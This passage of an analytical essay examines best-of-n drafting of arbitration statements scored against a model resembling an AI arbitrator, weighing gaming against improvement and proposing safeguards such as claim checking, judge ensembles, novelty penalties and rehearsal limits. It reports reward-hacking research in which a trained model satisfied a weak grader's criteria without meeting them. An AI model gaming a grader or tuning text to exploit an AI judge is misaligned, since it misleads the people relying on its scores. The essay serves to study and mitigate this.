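A fall in merit is the criterion closest to the harm that matters, but it can't show whether a particular case was gaming. In the earlier example, where merit makes up a quarter of the variance in scores, picking the best of 16 drafts raises merit on average. But about a quarter of the time, the chosen draft would still have less merit than a fresh one by chance. This criterion is therefore better for judging a practice over many disputes, while the knowledge criterion is better for blaming a particular party.

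### What the judge is supposed to find out

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) formalize the merit criterion in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. When people respond to a scoring rule by changing something it measures, the change is improvement if it raises, on average, the true quality behind the score, and gaming otherwise. In their example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more are improving. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, applicants who add contributions are gaming, because the extra work raises their score without making them better engineers.

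Whether the contractor's choice of draft is gaming depends on what counts as the draft's true quality. One standard is whether the owner owes the money for the third order. Wording can't change that, so by this standard all gains from drafting are gaming, including draft 13's. Draft 13 is an improvement if quality means how accurately and clearly the statement presents the case. This second standard makes more sense for a draft, because an arbitrator needs accurate statements to work out who is owed what.

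Miller and colleagues also show that a rule that scores only a symptom of quality can still encourage improvement, as long as improving is an easy way to produce the symptom. For example, a selector that rewards references to exhibits might lead a contractor to look for more exhibits. Best-of-n alone doesn't have this benefit, because the assistant writes all 16 drafts from the same file.

One response can also be partly gaming and partly improvement, such as a draft that adds both a missing date and a paragraph of bluster. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) presents a model that allows for such mixed responses, and in which the scoring rule affects which responses count as manipulation. Miller and colleagues note that calling something "gaming" often implies a moral judgement, usually from the viewpoint of whoever runs the system. They cite an argument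 that people may have a legitimate interest in controlling how a system classifies them, whether their response is called gaming or improvement.

### The case for rehearsal

Advocates have long tailored their arguments to the people who decide. Ciolino (2023), in *Harmonizing Legal Ethics Rules with Advocacy Norms*, traces the practice to Greek rhetoric of the 5th century BCE and notes that law schools still teach appeals to emotion and to the speaker's character. Some tactics had nothing to do with the case. Clarence Darrow, for example, is said to have put a wire in his cigar so that jurors would watch the ash instead of listening to his opponent.

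The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a tribunal (Rule 3.3) or to allude at trial to matters the lawyer doesn't reasonably believe are relevant (Rule 3.4(e)). According to Ciolino, courts and regulators universally ignore the bans on irrelevant persuasion. He proposes forbidding only objectively unreasonable techniques, and Draft 4's confident prose would almost certainly pass that test.

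Lawyers also test their arguments in advance on mock juries, groups of people who hear a rehearsal of the case and give their reactions. *Mock Trials* (2002), an article in the Michigan Bar Journal, lists finding the most persuasive arguments, strategies and evidence among the basic purposes of a mock trial. Selecting arguments by predicted reaction in this way can also make a case easier to follow, since long, complex explanations are the quickest way to lose a jury, as Lender, Hochstadt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Making the Most of Your Mock Jury Exercise*.

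A statement that a model can follow may help a human judge too. Wu (2026) reports in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* that the federal judge Xavier Rodriguez usually starts preparing for a hearing by feeding the filings into an AI tool, which produces a timeline and a list of the parties' claims. Draft 13, which dates the site conversation and names the people present, would give such a tool more detail to use than draft 4.

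The rules on preparing witnesses are a close parallel because they also deal with wording. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Horse Shedding a Witness* quotes a leading restatement of the law, under which a lawyer may rehearse testimony and suggest words that make the witness's meaning clear. The testimony must be truthful, according to the Minnesota Office of Lawyers Professional Responsibility's *Drawing the line on ethical witness preparation*. But the ABA's *Formal Opinion 508* cites a commentator who found considerable disagreement about where preparation ends and coaching begins. It also cites a 1993 appeal by two lawyers who had pressed a witness hard over her choice of words. The appeals court held that disbarring them was an abuse of discretion because there was no evidence of bad faith or false testimony. By analogy, testing 16 truthful wordings counts as preparation, but knowingly filing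 draft 9 does not.

### Why a model differs from a mock jury

Mock juries take time and money, and Lender and colleagues discuss them for "bet-the-company" litigation. A model can write and score 1,000 short statements for about $73 at the prices assumed earlier. The low cost is partly an advantage, since a small contractor could never have afforded a mock jury. But it also lets parties select drafts in every minor dispute, and from far more versions than any group of people would sit through.

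The bigger difference is how closely the rehearsal resembles the real decision, because mock jurors won't decide the case. If their reactions have a correlation of 0.6 with the real jury's, and the lawyers test two versions of an argument, the expected gain is 0.56 × 0.6, or about 0.34 standard deviations. Choosing among 16 drafts with the judge's own model gains about 1.50, more than four times as much, even after allowing for some random variation between runs.

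The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* comes close to that second situation. Its web page lists "testing strategies" among its uses and describes how one party uploads materials for both sides, then receives a simulated decision with an analysis of each issue. The page gives an August launch date for documents-only commercial and construction cases, while the association's March announcement covered only construction disputes. The owner could also use the simulator, which would even out the advantage but wouldn't make either statement more accurate.

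France has set a precedent for limiting how well a party may predict its judge. Its 2019 justice reform forbids reusing judges' identity data to evaluate, analyse or predict their professional practices, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, according to the ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*. McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions* explains that the French Constitutional Council upheld the ban, noting concerns that such analysis could encourage strategies for choosing courts and judges and so alter how justice functions. The ban protects identifiable people, so it probably wouldn't cover a simulation of an AI system, and the Council was concerned with choosing judges rather than drafts.

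### How much of the gain survives

To help settle the argument over the word "gaming," a researcher or an arbitration provider could test a selector in four steps.

1. Take many disputes and have an assistant write 16 statements for each.
2. Record the selector's score for its chosen draft and its average score for all 16, which is what a single draft would get on average.
3. Have an unrelated model and a group of people score the same drafts without knowing which one the selector chose.
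4. Check the claims in the drafts against the documents.

The result is the surviving share:

surviving share = rise in the outside judge's score / rise in the selector's score

Each rise is the chosen draft's score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation of that judge's scores for drafts of the same statement. If the scores follow bell curves, the share of the gain that remains under the second judge equals the correlation between the two judges' scores. In the earlier example, 60% of the gain would remain if the second judge were a similar model, and 25% if it were a person who shares none of the models' biases.

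Repeating the test with 2, 4, 16 and 100 drafts would help separate the causes. As long as the bell-curve assumption holds, noise and ordinary bias lower the surviving share by the same proportion at every number of drafts. If the share drops as drafts are added, that suggests the selector's errors increasingly determine which drafts it ranks highest. If the share stays high when other models judge the drafts but is low when people do, that suggests the models have a bias in common.

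A single dispute is weak evidence, because one draft can do well or badly by chance. If the true share is 25%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points either way would take about 110 disputes. Adding more model judges does not make up for having too few disputes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten model judges compare preferred and rejected responses, then analysed samples of 100 pairs. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

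Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on training. They trained a small model to satisfy lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers, and another model graded which criteria each answer met. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the criteria newly credited to each version of the small model. With GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, all three checkers rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria at first and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

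The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error were nearly the same. The most common, at 33%, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part requirement. Similarly, a selector looking for written approval of all three orders could accept a statement that proves approval of only two.

An unrelated judge can still miss a problem if it uses the same criteria as the selector. In another comparison, judges given the list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, while judges without it preferred the original's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. The surviving-gain test therefore needs some judges who haven't seen the selector's instructions. These results came from training, so they don't predict how much of the gain from choosing among 16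 drafts would survive.

### Several unlike judges

A long-standing remedy is to score drafts with several models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used groups of small reward models to choose among up to 12,500 answers per prompt. They combined the models' scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagreed. The last two methods showed no overoptimization, but the plain average did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

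Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of reward models reduced overoptimization, especially when the models differed from the earliest stage of training. Some failures remained because every model in the group made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a group with a shared bias leads to text that suits the biased average.

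Current models share a lot of bias. The ten open-model judges tested by Hossain and colleagues gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 92% on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Choosing frontier models from different companies made little difference, but the correlation between the errors of frontier models and small open models was only 0.07.

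Yet a panel's accuracy depends on more than its judges' independence. On the main test, a mixed panel of 11 frontier and open judges was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, while the three frontier models alone were right 93.3% of the time. The mixed panel did better on a second set of comparisons, 71.3% to 68.0%. Shared errors can also be skewed toward one kind of mistake. When all nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong, 51% of their errors were seeing a contradiction where there was none.

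A contractor who doesn't know the judge has a reason to use several selectors, since doing so raised the expected gain a little in the earlier example. But a contractor with an exact copy of the judge would do best to use it alone, because adding other selectors would make the selection match the judge less closely.

The deciding side has a better reason to average several models. In the same example, if the AAA averaged three models and the contractor could copy only one of them, the share of the rise in the judge's score that comes from merit would increase from 25% to 34%. Averaging an unlimited number of similar models would increase it to 42%, and the rest of the rise would come from the bias those models share.

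### Marking down unusual drafts

*From Curiosity to Caution* describes a way to avoid choosing drafts that score well because the reward model is inaccurate on unfamiliar text. The method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network's error is larger on unfamiliar kinds of text, so it indicates how unusual a draft is. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from each draft's score before choosing one.

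They trained the network only on answers to grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets of questions. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any number of drafts, followed by the accuracy with 512 drafts.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
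| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall. On the harder questions, ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary answer worked best. Apparently, a selector's scores can make the choice worse when the material is too far beyond what it can judge reliably. Anyone who uses a selector trained on chatbot conversations to choose legal documents runs this risk.

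In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer near the top of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The answer also lacked the required format, which may be why it dropped, rather than the mistake. Draft 9 would be harder to catch, because a false statement that the owner approved three orders in writing looks like any other sentence in a construction claim. The penalty might even lower Draft 13's score if few claimants admit that an order was oral.

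The party or its software supplier would have to adopt this method, and both have a reason to, since it helps them avoid choosing a draft that only the selector scores highly. But it requires access to the reward model's internals, which a customer of a commercial chatbot doesn't have. An arbitrator has less reason to use it, because marking down unusual statements would penalize unusual claims, some of which are good. This kind of safeguard protects the contractor from a bad proxy but gives the owner no extra protection from draft 9.

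### Checking claims and limiting length

Checking claims against the documents directly addresses the problem with draft 9. Suppose one draft in twenty contains the false claim of approval. The chance that at least one of 16 drafts contains it is 56%, and a selector that strongly favours the claim will pick one that does. If the contractor's software first discards four out of five such drafts, the chance that at least one remains falls to about 15%. The check has to come before the selection because otherwise the contractor discovers the false claim only after picking the draft.

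A contractor has mixed reasons to run this check. It helps the contractor avoid false claims that the owner would expose, and a lawyer who knowingly files a false claim risks discipline. But the check costs the contractor money when a false claim would win and probably go unnoticed. The arbitrator's side and the owner both have a clear reason to check, and the owner can point out the missing signature in its reply. But neither can verify the site conversation, because the file has no record of it.

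A length limit leaves less room for padding. In the earlier example, where 96% of claims are accurate, cutting a statement from 30 claims to ten would lower the chance that it contains a false one from 71% to 34%. The tribunal has to impose the limit on both sides, because a contractor has no reason to be brief alone if the judge favours long arguments, as the model judges in Khan and colleagues' debates did. In a complicated dispute, the limit may exclude needed evidence. It also doesn't weaken the selection, which is as strong among 16 short statements as among 16 long ones.

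### Disclosing drafts and limiting rehearsals

Courts and even individual judges disagree about whether lawyers should disclose their use of AI, and New York's court system discourages disclosure requirements, according to the R Street Institute. The institute argues that lawyers overstated arguments and cited irrelevant precedents long before computers, and that their existing duties of candour and accuracy are enough.

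Those duties cover draft 9 but not the strength of selection. Disclosing that AI helped with a statement doesn't reveal that either, because the statement could be the only draft or the best of 1,000. A useful disclosure would include the number of drafts, the selector, and whether the selector resembles the judge. An arbitrator could then read the statement with more suspicion, though trusting all selected drafts less would hurt draft 13 as much as draft 4. A contractor who expects this suspicion has good reason to understate the number of drafts, and the owner can't check it.

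The AAA could do more about rehearsals on its own simulator, because it runs the system and can count them. If it allowed three tests per dispute instead of 16, the expected gain from an exact copy of the judge would fall from 1.77 standard deviations to 0.85. The AAA could also limit what the simulator reports. The simulator provides an issue-by-issue analysis, which gives a contractor more information for choosing between drafts. If it reported only who wins the third order, a contractor could not tell one winning draft from another. Where half the possible drafts win, that would cap selection at 0.69 nats, however many drafts the contractor tests. Where only one in twenty wins, the cap would be 3.0 nats, so hiding the details restrains selection least in the weakest cases.

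Such limits would make the simulator less useful to the parties who want it. But the AI Arbitrator can decide a case only if both sides consent, as Quinn Emanuel notes. An owner can refuse if it suspects the contractor has rehearsed its statement on a near-copy of the judge. This gives the AAA a reason to limit rehearsals or offer both sides the same number.
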